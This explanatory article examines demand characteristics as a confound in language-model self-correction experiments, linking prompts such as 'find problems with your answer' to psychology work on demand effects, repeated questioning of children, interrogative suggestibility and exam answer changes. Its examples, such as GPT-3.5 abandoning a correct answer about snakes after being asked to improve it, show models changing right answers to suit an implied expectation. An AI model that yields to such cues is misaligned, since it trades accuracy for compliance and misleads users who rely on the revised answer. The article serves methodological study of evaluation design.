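# Demand characteristics as a confound in self-critique and self-correction experiments

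## What is a self-correction experiment, and how can its wording bias the result?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In self-correction, a model revises its own earlier answer. In a self-correction experiment, researchers ask a model a question, ask it to review what it wrote, and compare the accuracy of the first and second answers. If the second answers are more accurate, researchers usually conclude that the model can find and fix its own mistakes.

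That conclusion assumes that the model changed its answers because it found something wrong with them. But a request such as "find problems with your answer" suggests that problems exist, and a model trained to follow instructions may change its answer to suit the request. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. Orne (1962) gave this name, in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, to anything in an experiment that reveals to participants which result the experimenter hopes for. Corneille and Lush (2023) use a separate term, demand effects, for the changes that these cues produce in the results.

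The bias can inflate or deflate a result. If an experiment tests only answers that were initially wrong, a prompt that hints at an error can raise accuracy but not lower it, because there are no correct answers to lose. If most of the first answers were right, the same hint usually lowers accuracy, because the model changes correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### The protocol

Most self-correction experiments have three steps. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a typical version on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The model first solved a problem and explained its reasoning, and this answer served as the baseline. The researchers then wrote, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model's reply, a written assessment of its own work, is called a self-critique. A third message asked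 the model to improve its answer based on the problems it had found. The researchers allowed up to two rounds of critique and revision.

A shorter, two-step form skips the written critique. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call it direct refinement in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey of the field. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used it for mathematics in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. After the first solution, they told the model that "there might be an error in the solution above" and instructed it to correct the error, if any, and rewrite the solution. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used two steps for logic puzzles and word games and three for harder reasoning questions, where they expected a separate critique to identify specific gaps. In the three-step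 form, a hint can appear in the request for a critique, the request for a new answer, or both.

Researchers also distinguish experiments by the information the model gets. In intrinsic self-correction, a term that Huang and colleagues defined, the model gets no outside information about whether its first answer was right. In assisted correction, it does. A code interpreter may run the model's program and return an error message, a search engine may find a page that contradicts the answer, or a person may comment on it. The experimenter may also use an oracle label, the known right answer, to decide which answers the model should revise. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that correction works when reliable feedback of this sort is available. This is to be expected, because feedback such as an error message is evidence of a mistake. But as Stav and colleagues point out, we learn little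 from such results about whether the model can recognise its own mistakes, which the intrinsic experiment tests more directly.

A presupposing prompt, a review request that assumes or strongly hints at an error, blurs this distinction. The experiment counts as intrinsic because it uses no tool, human helper or label, but the model still receives a message about its first answer that may be false. Even careful designs can contain mixed signals. Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts added no new task information, labels or constraints. In one critique prompt, they ask for a neutral stance that assumes neither a right answer nor a wrong one, but they open the same prompt by casting the model as a "strict, skeptical, and meticulous critic".

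### Four outcomes and one score

In such an experiment, a right first answer can stay right or turn wrong, and a wrong one can stay wrong or turn right. The gain is the accuracy of the second answers minus that of the first. Only two of these four outcomes affect the gain. A change from wrong to right adds one correct answer, and a change from right to wrong, called a false alarm, removes one.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tracked these outcomes across 29 models with publicly released weights. The table gives the counts for one run on GSM8K and one on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

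| Outcome | Effect on accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to right | none | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right to wrong | one answer lost | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong to right | one answer gained | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong to wrong | none | 708 | 227 |

Each model corrected 35% of its wrong answers, but the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points while the larger model's fell by 1.1. The results differed because the larger model had few wrong answers to correct and many right answers to lose. The smaller model also changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, which its overall gain hides.

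A gain at or near zero is no easier to interpret, because it can occur when no answers change or when repairs and losses roughly cancel out. In another of Zhang's runs, the model OLMo-3-7B scored 533 correct answers before and after self-correction because the procedure kept every first answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus finished four correct answers below its starting point, after 27 wrong answers became right and 31 right answers became wrong.

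Counting all four outcomes is therefore better than reporting the gain. It still leaves open why any particular answer changed.

### A snake in tall grass

*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the difficulty. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, where one can find a snake in tall grass. The options were a tree, a jar, pet shops, a field and a tropical forest. The model correctly chose the field.

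They then asked the model to review its answer and find problems. It noted a potential problem, that snakes also live in forests and near water, but concluded that the field was still the correct choice. When they told it, "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer," it switched to the tropical forest, saying that this was one of the places where snakes live.

In a second conversation, they asked the same question, and the model again chose the field. This time they asked it to verify whether the response gave the most appropriate answer. The model responded that snakes do live in other places but that the question specifically mentions tall grass, and it kept the field as its answer.

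In both conversations the model mentioned that snakes live elsewhere too, but it treated this as a problem to fix under one wording and as irrelevant under the other. The critique had kept the original answer, and the model changed it to the tropical forest only after being asked to improve it. The original answer contained no error, so the discovery of an error can't explain the change.

The same two requests can produce a success that is just as hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues reproduce a conversation about Christina, who invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come. Bags cost $2 each, so she spends $24. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent friends and then also multiplied by 0.75, which counts the absences twice and gives $18. When asked to find problems, it said it had been wrong to state that Christina needs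 0.75 bags per guest, although the problem itself gives that figure. The model then multiplied 16 by 0.75 and got $24. This counts as a change from wrong to right, even though the critique named the wrong fault. Perhaps the model partly detected its real mistake, or perhaps it took the request as a hint that its answer was wrong, recalculated, and happened to get the right answer.

Two conversations about snakes are weak evidence, and a hint does not always change the answer. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model asked to find problems in a correct salary calculation reported none and kept its figure. Their accuracy results over six datasets mostly agree with the snake conversations. Zhang controlled the comparison more tightly, holding the first answers fixed and varying only the review instruction, with 11 models and five instructions on BoolQ. The more forcefully an instruction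 encouraged switching, the more harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones. All five instructions lowered accuracy on average. The one Zhang calls neutral lowered it least, but it favoured keeping the first answer, because it told the model not to change that answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it.

Both directions of the bias may be present in the study by Kumar and colleagues. Before any special training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems. After reading that there might be an error, it solved 41.4%. The trained version went from 60.0% to 64.4%. The headline improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between the trained model's 4.4-point gain and the untrained model's 11.2-point loss, so it would have been only 4.4 points if the untrained model had left its answers alone. It is uncertain how much of the loss the hint caused, but the untrained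 model lost only one point under Self-Refine, an older method with different instructions.

### Why the cause of a change matters

Researchers cite these gains and losses as evidence about what models can do. Liu and colleagues concluded from their positive results that models have an intrinsic ability to correct themselves, while Huang and colleagues concluded from their negative results that models cannot yet correct their own reasoning. Kumar and colleagues treat the share of right answers that turn wrong as measuring how well a model understands what makes a response correct. If the wording of the request causes much of the change, all three interpretations need adjusting, the negative conclusion as much as the positive one.

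This also matters in practice because some systems run a review step automatically and show the user only the final answer. A review prompt that looked good on a set of known errors may do harm in such systems, where most first answers are right and nobody compares the two versions.

### Three other sources of an apparent gain

Besides demand characteristics, critics of the field have focused on three other reasons to doubt a gain, each of which could be present even if the request were perfectly neutral.

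The most general confound is extra computation. A model that reviews its answer gets a second try and more room to reason, and either may help even if the model detects no error. Huang and colleagues tested this on debate, a method in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Debate raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.0%, using nine responses per question. Taking the most common answer among nine independent responses, with no criticism, gave 88.2%. Liu and colleagues report a smaller case, in which GPT-3.5 first answered commonsense questions without explaining its answers. A review that began with reasoning raised its score from 75.35% to 75.92%, the same score it got when it reasoned the first time. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which compares model revision with human revision, argues that a model prompted with its own answer generates a new one rather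 than really revising it. The natural check is a re-ask baseline, in which the experimenter asks the original question again.

Self-correction can also seem to help because the first prompt was unclear. In one test of Self-Refine, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly say that it must use all of them. In the feedback step, the model then had to identify the missing concepts. Coverage rose from 44.0% to 67.0% in the original study and from 53.0% to 61.1% when Huang and colleagues repeated it. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% on the first attempt and fell to 75.1% after self-correction, so the earlier gain had come from telling the model what the task was.

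Oracle labels have the largest effect. If the experimenter uses the known answers to stop the review whenever the model is right, no right answer can turn wrong. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with this help, but fell to 38.1% after one round of review without it. Random guessing would have produced most of the gain. After a wrong answer, guessing among the other four options without repeats finds the right one within two tries half the time, which would have raised the score to 87.9%.

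Some experiments use oracle labels to select only wrong answers for revision, so any hint in the prompt that the answer is wrong is true. This makes the effects of the labels and the hint easy to confuse, but removing the labels leaves the hint in place. Huang and colleagues removed the labels, but in their main runs on arithmetic and commonsense questions they still asked the models to find problems. They suggested that this request might push a model towards another option on CommonSenseQA, and they tried more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. Accuracy still fell with every wording, though by different amounts, so the hint cannot fully explain their negative result. Kamoi and colleagues later drew up a checklist for the field that requires strong first prompts, no oracle labels and, for any claim to beat other methods, baselines that use comparable compute. It has no item on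 whether the review request implies that the answer is wrong.

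## How do demand effects work in psychology, and how are they controlled?

The idea of demand characteristics came out of research on hypnosis. Orne, then at Harvard Medical School, wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does. To test this, he needed a task that people would refuse or soon abandon when they were not hypnotized, but he and his colleagues could not find one.

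### The helpful participant

In one pilot study, each participant received about 2,000 sheets of random digits and instructions to add up every adjacent pair, a total of 224 additions per sheet. The experimenter took the participant's watch, promised to return eventually and left. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before the participant did. The researchers then made the work more obviously pointless. After each sheet, participants picked up a card with instructions to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. Every card had the same instructions, yet people still tended to work for several hours. They later explained that they thought the task was a test of endurance or something similar.

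Orne's team also asked some acquaintances for a favour and then told them to do five push-ups, and they typically asked "Why?" Others, who had agreed to take part in an experiment, typically responded to the same instruction by asking "Where?"

These were informal trials with three or four people in a group. They also show obedience to explicit instructions, which is not in itself a demand effect. Orne connected the two through the participants' motives. He argued that people put up with such tasks because they believe research matters and want their own part in it to be useful. Many ask at the end whether they have ruined the experiment. Someone with this attitude will treat a study as a problem to solve, working out what the experimenter hopes to show and then helping to show it. Orne called such a person a "good subject".

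Participants can pick up clues about what the experimenter expects from campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner or the procedure itself. Orne remarked that if a test is given twice with some treatment in between, even the dullest student knows that the experimenter expects a change. Self-correction experiments also test a model twice with a treatment in between.

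Orne thought that participants do not always comply on purpose. He suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose of a study without making it obvious. Participants who fully realize what the experimenter wants may lean the other way in an effort to be honest.

A later experiment from Orne's laboratory tested the cues by themselves. Other researchers had reported striking effects of sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours cut off from most sights and sounds. Orne suspected that the alarming preparations caused some of these effects. His participants spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button. The ten people in the control group had no button, and the researchers told them they were controls. Neither group underwent sensory deprivation, but the groups differed in the direction Orne had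 predicted on 13 of 14 measures. Only six of these differences passed a lenient test of statistical significance, although the overall difference was clear (p = 0.001). The study was small, but unlike the pilot trials, it varied the cues and kept the physical conditions the same.

### The experimenter's expectations

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal studied a related problem, now known as the experimenter expectancy effect. Experimenters who expect a certain result may unintentionally treat participants a little differently, and so help to produce it. Corneille and Lush describe a 2012 example in which Doyen and colleagues repeated a well-known study of whether reminders of old age make people walk more slowly. Participants walked slower or faster depending on which the experimenter expected.

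Rosenthal's effect begins with the experimenter's beliefs. It overlaps with demand characteristics when the experimenter's manner reveals the hypothesis, but printed instructions or a scripted prompt to a language model can also carry demand characteristics without an experimenter present. The two therefore need different remedies. Blinding experimenters to group assignment prevents them from treating the groups differently, but it does not fix a leading question in the script.

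Rosenthal also found that awareness can weaken a bias. When he tried to increase experimenters' bias by paying them for "good results", the bias fell markedly. Orne thought the payment had made them too conscious of their own wishes, much as an obvious hint can put a participant on guard.

### Noticing, wanting and doing

Corneille and Lush divide the participant's role in demand effects into three levels. First, participants may guess the hypothesis correctly, guess it wrongly, or have no view of it. Second, they may want to comply with the hypothesis they believe is being tested, or to resist it. Third, they need a strategy for producing the response they have in mind.

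A demand effect need not favour the experimenter's hypothesis. A helpful participant who guesses the hypothesis wrongly will work against it, while a hostile participant who guesses its exact opposite may support the real hypothesis by trying to undermine the guessed one.

The strategies differ in how honest they are. Some participants fake a response, and others deliberately imagine an effect until they feel it. According to Corneille and Lush, others produce a real experience without realising that they are doing so, through an ability called phenomenological control. In a 1966 experiment, people tasted distilled water and had to say whether it contained salt. In later interviews, about 30% said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt. A result can therefore reflect demand effects even when participants are sincere.

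Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, point out that participants who know the hypothesis and want to support it may not know how. In most survey experiments, each person sees only one version of the material, so they would have to work out what the other versions contain and which answer to their own version would produce the predicted difference.

### Why random assignment is not enough

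Random assignment normally protects an experiment from outside influences, because these affect both groups alike. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) show in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* why this protection can fail. The difference that a researcher observes between two groups is made up as follows:

observed difference = true difference + demand effect in the treatment group − demand effect in the control group

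If the two demand effects are equal, they cancel out, but they will not be equal if the treatment is itself the cue. The paper's example is a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of $10 to give to another. Suppose that people would naturally give $4, whether or not the recipient knows about the choice. Participants who learn that the recipient knows may conclude that the experimenter wants generosity, and give $5. Participants who learn that the recipient does not know may conclude that the experimenter wants selfishness, and give nothing. The experiment then shows a difference of $5 when the true difference is zero. A presupposing prompt creates the same problem, because the request to review an answer is both the treatment and the cue.

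### Asking participants what they thought

Orne's most obvious remedy was to ask participants afterwards what they believed the study was about. He advised starting with open questions and pressing anyone who claimed not to know. But he warned of a "pact of ignorance". Participants suspect that knowing too much will disqualify them, and experimenters do not want to throw away data, so neither side tries hard to bring out what participants had guessed. Corneille and Lush cite a study by Nichols and Maner in which participants heard the hypothesis at the start and none admitted knowing it at the end.

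Asking participants whether they guessed a study's purpose can miss real awareness if the questions are vague, but pointed questions can also create it. This problem arose in a 1960s dispute over the finding that people come to like a nonsense syllable if they repeatedly see it alongside pleasant words. Insko and Oakes asked participants whether they had felt they were supposed to rate the syllables in a particular way, and concluded that awareness of the hypothesis was not critical to the effect. Page used a 17-item questionnaire and found the effect only in people who had noticed both the pairings and the purpose of the study. Staats, whose work Page was criticising, replied that such a thorough questionnaire practically required people to say they had seen through the experiment.

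One way round this is to question people who never take part. Orne and Riecken independently proposed this procedure, now often called the non-experiment. The researcher explains the whole study to a separate group and shows them the materials. These people then say what they think the hypothesis is, or fill in the final tests as if they had been through the treatment. Because they have not been through it, they cannot base their guesses on their own behaviour in the study. If their responses match those of the real participants, the cues may have been enough to produce the result.

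For his hypnosis research, Orne recruited people who could not be hypnotised and asked them to pretend that they were. The experimenter saw hypnotised subjects and simulators in random order, without knowing which were which. The simulators fooled even well-trained hypnotists, so behaviour that both groups showed was poor evidence of a special hypnotic state.

Orne later called these methods quasi-controls. They can show that the cues were sufficient to produce a result, but not that the cues did produce it. For example, hypnotised people may behave just as simulators do, but for different reasons. Orne accepted this limit and saw the methods as a way to find alternative explanations that the original design had not ruled out.

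### Hiding the purpose

Other controls are meant to hide the hypothesis from participants. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. Orne noted that this often blinds the doctors better than the patients, who can compare side effects with others on the ward. Psychological treatments are even harder to disguise, and he recommended checking whether participants had guessed which group they were in.

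A cover story gives participants a false purpose for the study. Mummolo and Peterson give the example of a study of racial attitudes whose participants were told it was about "people and places in the news". There is an ethical objection to deceiving people, and the deception may not work. Students in Orne's day already expected psychologists to lie to them. Whether or not participants believe the cover story, they still have some idea of what the study is for, and that idea may affect the results in ways the experimenter cannot predict.

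Many researchers also prefer between-subjects designs, which require larger samples but give participants less chance to notice what varies, because each sees only one condition. Researchers disagree about whether this precaution is necessary. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston compared designs in 2021 and concluded that survey researchers could largely stop worrying about repeated measurement. A later paper, *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, objects that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practised respondents. Self-correction research has to use repeated measurement whichever view is right.

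### Sending opposite signals

With all these methods, the researcher still doesn't know how much demand remains. De Quidt and colleagues instead added demand on purpose. They told one group that they expected participants to do more of something than normal, and another group that they expected less. If these signals are stronger than any hint already in the experiment, behaviour free of demand should lie between the two groups' averages.

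The method also puts bounds on a treatment effect. To find the lowest plausible value, the researcher asks the treatment group for less of the measured behavior and the control group for more, then takes the difference between the groups. Reversing the requests gives the highest plausible value.

The study included seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and eleven standard tasks from economics, including games of trust, giving and investment. In one task, participants pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. Some received a fixed payment, and others earned an extra cent for every 100 points. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individuals differ from one another.

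| | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "We expect" participants to do more, or less, than they normally would | "You will do us a favor" by doing more, or less, than you normally would |
| Average gap between the "more" and "less" groups | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| Range across the eleven tasks | near 0 to 0.29 | 0.23 to 1.06 |
| Bounds on the effect of extra pay on effort | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.23 to 1.21 |

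Telling participants what the experimenters expected changed their behaviour only a little, and in most tasks the change was not statistically significant. Asking participants to act a certain way as a favour changed their behaviour in every task. Extra pay increased effort even when participants were asked for these favours, so demand effects alone cannot explain the increase, but they make the size of the pay effect very uncertain.

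The bounds depend on two assumptions. The first is that people generally go along with the signal rather than defy it. In a test of this, some participants played a game twice, with a strong signal only the second time. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% did the opposite. The second assumption, that the added signal is stronger than the hidden one, is harder to check because nobody can observe how participants would behave with no cues at all. The paper argues that its weak signals are already more informative than the hints in a typical study. That seems reasonable for a neutrally worded economic game, but less so for an experiment whose ordinary instructions tell people to look for mistakes.

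### How large are demand effects?

Mummolo and Peterson looked for demand effects in political science by repeating five published survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants. One of the experiments tests whether people are more willing to allow a white supremacist rally after reading an article that stresses free speech. The researchers randomly gave some participants a hint about the hypothesis or a plain statement of it, and in some versions they gave different groups opposite predictions. On average, the treatment effect did not differ detectably between participants who had this information and those who did not.

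Mummolo and Peterson next offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the bonus increased the treatment effect by 14 percentage points in a study of attitudes to war and by about five in a study of welfare. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, even the bonus had no effect. They conclude that most respondents are unable to produce demand effects. But for the Mechanical Turk workers, unwillingness seems at least as good an explanation, since in one study they clearly could support the hypothesis when paid to.

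A less reassuring explanation for the null results is that participants were not paying attention. Many could not pick out the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it, and people who ignore the instructions will also ignore any hints in them. A blog discussion, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), raised this objection, drawing on Sood's work on the noisiness of online surveys. If it is right, we can learn little from the findings about participants who read the instructions carefully.

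In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs and behaviour separately. In one experiment, a dictator game, participants divided a dollar. Of those told that the researchers expected more giving, 57% later said that the hypothesis was about large gifts, compared with 14% of those told nothing and 7% of those told the opposite. Yet the three groups gave almost the same amounts (35, 32 and 31 cents). A moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes to a group gave similar results. Based on all three experiments, with 2,252 people, Woodley and colleagues judge that any demand effects are probably smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. Effects as small as those de Quidt and colleagues found with their weak signals could therefore still exist.

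Results vary more across the wider literature. In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles and colleagues combined 252 results from 52 studies that had deliberately varied what participants knew about the hypothesis. On average, cues about the hypothesis moved responses towards it by 0.21 standard deviations. But the prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new study is likely to fall, ran from −0.46 to 0.89, so a cue can have a large effect in some settings and push people away from the hypothesis in others. Woodley and colleagues mention, for example, that habitual players of violent video games played down their aggression when they believed the researchers wanted to link it to the games.

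Part of the conflict comes from the choice of participants. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis tested students in person, and the effects were smaller online, where both Mummolo and Peterson and Woodley and colleagues did all their work. The kind of conclusion being drawn also matters. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* describes a worst case in which a hypothetical ill-intentioned researcher sends strong, opposite signals to the two groups being compared. These signals never cancelled or reversed a real difference, but in larger online samples they produced apparent differences where the true difference was zero.

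In a recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough and that the likely impact is limited. This fits the evidence on well-designed economics experiments, but it doesn't show that a particular cue is harmless, just as Orne's participants who kept adding numbers don't show that it is decisive. With a prediction interval that includes both large positive and moderate negative effects, even the direction of the bias in a new setting is uncertain. Researchers have to measure it in that setting by changing the cue and keeping the rest of the experiment the same.

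## What do people do when asked the same question twice?

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget built a repeated question into one of his best-known tests of children's reasoning. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, describes the version for number. A child sees a row of ten red checkers above a row of ten blue ones, paired off so the rows are plainly equal. The experimenter asks whether both rows have the same number, spreads one row out, and asks again. Children of five or younger tend to say "the same" the first time and then say that the longer row has more. By seven or eight, most say "the same" both times, as adults do. Piaget concluded that younger children do not yet grasp conservation, the principle that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes.

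### Asking children only once

Adults rarely repeat a question after hearing a right answer, so another possible explanation is that a child takes the second question as a sign that the first answer was wrong, or that the experimenter now wants a different one.

In 1974, Rose and Blank tested this by asking only the second question, after the change. According to ShortCutsTV (2011), a producer of psychology teaching materials, six-year-olds were more likely to answer correctly when asked once than when asked twice. Samuel and Bryant made the same comparison on a larger scale in 1984, with 252 children aged from about five to eight and a half, and also found fewer errors with one question. Children still made errors when asked only once, especially the youngest.

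Later researchers have disagreed about how much the repeated question explains. Baucal and Stepanović (2006), in *Conservation or conversation*, reanalysed the earlier studies and proposed a more direct test of whether the second question misleads children who already understand conservation. Work with Serbian schoolchildren, who took standard and modified versions of a task with liquids, suggests that children also change their answers for other reasons.

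In Piaget's test, unlike in a self-correction experiment, the experimenter visibly does something between the two questions. Nearly every child also gets the first question right, and the right answer to the second is the same, so a child who takes the repetition as a hint to change their answer can only do worse. In a self-correction experiment that uses only wrong first answers, taking that hint can only help.

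Researchers who study child witnesses have repeated questions with nothing in between. In *The effect of question repetition within interviews on young children's eyewitness recall* (2006), 136 children aged five, seven and nine watched a 15-minute presentation and, a week later, answered 20 questions three times each. They changed their answers more often when a question was unanswerable, and their accuracy on those questions fell with repetition. The psychologist Amina Memon found that five- and seven-year-olds recalled more about a staged event when they heard open questions a second time, but that repeating closed questions made their answers somewhat less accurate. A child can add detail when an open question is repeated, but can change a yes-or-no answer only by reversing it.

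### Does the person asking know the answer?

If children treat a repeated question as a hint, they should pay more attention to it when the person asking knows the answer. In *Is that your final answer?*, Gonzalez, Shafto and colleagues (2012) worked out when taking the hint would be rational.

Suppose that an adult knows which of two cups hides a sticker, and a child guesses. If the guess is right, the adult says "correct" with probability α and otherwise asks "Is that your final guess?" If it is wrong, she says "incorrect" with probability β and otherwise asks the same neutral question. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, a child who hears the neutral question should reason as follows:

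odds that the guess is wrong = odds before the question × (1 − β) / (1 − α)

When α and β are equal, the question carries no information. But many adults would rather confirm a right answer than reject a wrong one, so α is larger than β, the fraction is larger than 1, and the question is evidence of a mistake. If the adult does not know where the sticker is, what she says cannot depend on its location, so the child learns nothing from it.

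Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions*, checked whether parents talk this way, using recordings of mothers at home with children aged two to six. Among the answers that mothers responded to and the researchers could mark as right or wrong, mothers asked a neutral follow-up question after 35% of the 20 wrong answers and 8% of the 64 right ones. Hearing a neutral question should therefore raise a child's estimate of the odds that she made a mistake more than fourfold. If she had thought her answer as likely to be right as wrong, she should now think there is about an 80% chance that it is wrong. If she had been 90% sure it was right, that chance should rise to only about one in three, and she should keep her answer. The percentages come from only a dozen neutral questions, so the exact multiplier is uncertain.

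To test the prediction, Gonzalez and colleagues had 32 preschoolers guess which cup hid a sticker. The experimenter either looked under the cups first or said she would not look and so did not know the answer. After each guess she asked, "Is that your final guess; which cup do you think has the sticker inside?" Children switched cups on 58% of trials when she knew the answer and on 33% when she did not. The statistical test treated each child's three guesses as if from different children, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

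Bonawitz and colleagues avoided that problem by counting only one guess per child. Their four experiments included 224 children, and some of the data came from the earlier project. The experiments differed mainly in what the child saw or heard before the guess that counted.

| Before the guess that counted | Switched when the asker knew | Switched when the asker did not know |
|---|---|---|
| The asker queried another adult's wrong answers, then confirmed two of the child's guesses | 14 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
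| The asker confirmed two guesses | 12 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| The asker confirmed one guess and rejected one | 22 of 36 | 13 of 36 |
| No practice | 14 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

The experimenter used the same words in both columns, so neutral wording does not guarantee a neutral effect. Children switched answers least when they had no practice and the experimenter did not know the answer. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that without practice, children may have thought she had not heard them.

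The children knew nothing about where the sticker was, so switching could not change their accuracy on average. The experiments therefore cleanly measure how children respond to the asker, but do not show how they would respond if they had good reason to believe their first answer. The formula also predicts that children will switch less often when a knowledgeable adult tends to query right answers and reject wrong ones. The researchers tried using such an adult, but stopped because she made the children uncomfortable.

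Explaining why a question is being repeated can weaken the hint that the first answer was wrong. Bonawitz and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Howie and others in which four-year-olds changed fewer answers when the interviewer gave them a reason for asking again.

### Telling people that they made mistakes

The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale replaces the hint with a plain statement. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson designed it to measure how easily people give way under questioning. In one version, people hear a story about a woman who is robbed of her handbag on holiday in Spain. They say what they remember and then answer 20 questions, 15 of which are leading. The interviewer then tells them firmly that they have made a number of errors and asks all the questions again. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* explains that people are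 told this however well they did.

*How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate* defines the test's scores. Yield 1 measures how far people accept the misleading suggestions in the first round, and Yield 2 measures this in the second. Shift measures how far they change their answers after the criticism, for better or worse.

The basic reason for reading Shift as a response to pressure is that the criticism contains no information about the story, so it cannot help anyone remember it. *The Effects of Interrogative Pressure in Simulated Forensic Interviews* (McGroarty, 2007) reviews evidence for this reading. When Baxter and Boon had interviewers deliver the criticism in a friendly, firm or stern manner, Shift rose with the sternness. When Singh and Gudjonsson tested people again a week after they had heard the story, Yield went up, as expected if memories had faded,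 but Shift went down slightly. Singh and Gudjonsson thought the procedure might have become familiar and its demand characteristics less credible, so this result does not completely separate memory from pressure.

Praise has the opposite effect to criticism. Szpitalak and Polczyk (2020), in *Reducing interrogative suggestibility*, had people write down their greatest achievements and then gave them favourable feedback. Telling them they had a good memory lowered both Yield and Shift, while telling them they were very independent in their judgements lowered only Shift, even though that feedback had nothing to do with how well they remembered the story.

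Memory still plays some part. In 1988, Register and Kihlstrom repeated the questions without criticizing the first answers, and people still changed some of them. They may have taken the repetition itself as criticism, or they may have remembered the story less well the second time. A Shift score alone also doesn't distinguish people who came to doubt their answers from people who merely went along with the interviewer. In another study that McGroarty describes, participants told to give in to whatever the interviewer seemed to want scored higher on every measure and looked much like people who were really vulnerable to pressure.

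### Criticism against a neutral request

McGroarty's first experiment comes closest to comparing a presupposing prompt with a neutral one. He showed 88 adults a 77-second video of a briefcase being stolen in the street and asked them up to 29 questions about it, none overtly leading. Every participant then answered the questions again. Before this second round, the interviewer told half of them that other people had done better and that they should try again. He thanked the other half and said he was repeating the questions to make sure he had recorded their answers correctly.

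| | Neutral request | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers changed | 3.88% | 10.81% |
| Changes towards accuracy | 24 | 41 |
| Changes away from accuracy | 13 | 57 |

People who heard the neutral request made 24 changes towards accuracy and 13 away from it. Those who heard the criticism made more changes away from accuracy than towards it. The two groups were the same size, but the criticised group made 17 more changes towards accuracy than the neutral group and 44 more away from it, which suggests that most of the extra changes did harm. If McGroarty had counted only the changes towards accuracy, criticism would have looked like the better way to help witnesses correct themselves.

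The increase in changes is better established than the loss of accuracy. In other research with similar materials, people given more supportive negative feedback also changed more answers than those given neutral feedback, but the type of feedback did not affect accuracy. Pillersdorf, Wysman and Scoboria (2017), in *Witnesses Interpret Repetition of Interview Questions As an Invitation to Change Responses*, found that people changed answers after negative, neutral and positive feedback alike, and made the fewest changes after feedback about consistency.

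### Changing answers in exams

*Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (Kruger, Wirtz and Miller, 2005) notes that most answer changes on multiple-choice exams are from wrong to right and that people who change answers usually improve their scores, contrary to the advice students often hear to trust their first instinct. A summary of the work from New York University's Stern School of Business cites a review of 33 studies, none of which found that test-takers did worse because they changed answers. Changes were twice as likely to produce a right answer as a wrong one.

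Kruger and his colleagues think the bad advice survives partly because of regret. Students who change a right answer to a wrong one blame themselves more than students who keep a wrong answer they should have changed.

Students choose which answers to change, and they presumably pick the ones they doubt. The two-to-one ratio therefore does not show that changing answers is generally a good idea, even though people appear to revise well when nobody suggests that they are wrong and badly when somebody does. A student might have 80 of 100 answers right and doubt ten, of which only four are right. If she changes all ten, she can lose at most four marks. We can infer little from her success with those ten about what would happen if she had to reconsider the other 90, of which 76 are right.

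Choice cannot explain the whole contrast, because McGroarty's witnesses also chose which answers to change. After the neutral request, their helpful changes outnumbered their harmful ones by nearly two to one, much as in exams, but after criticism the harmful changes outnumbered the helpful ones. Criticism seems to have made the witnesses less selective, so they also changed answers they had less reason to doubt.

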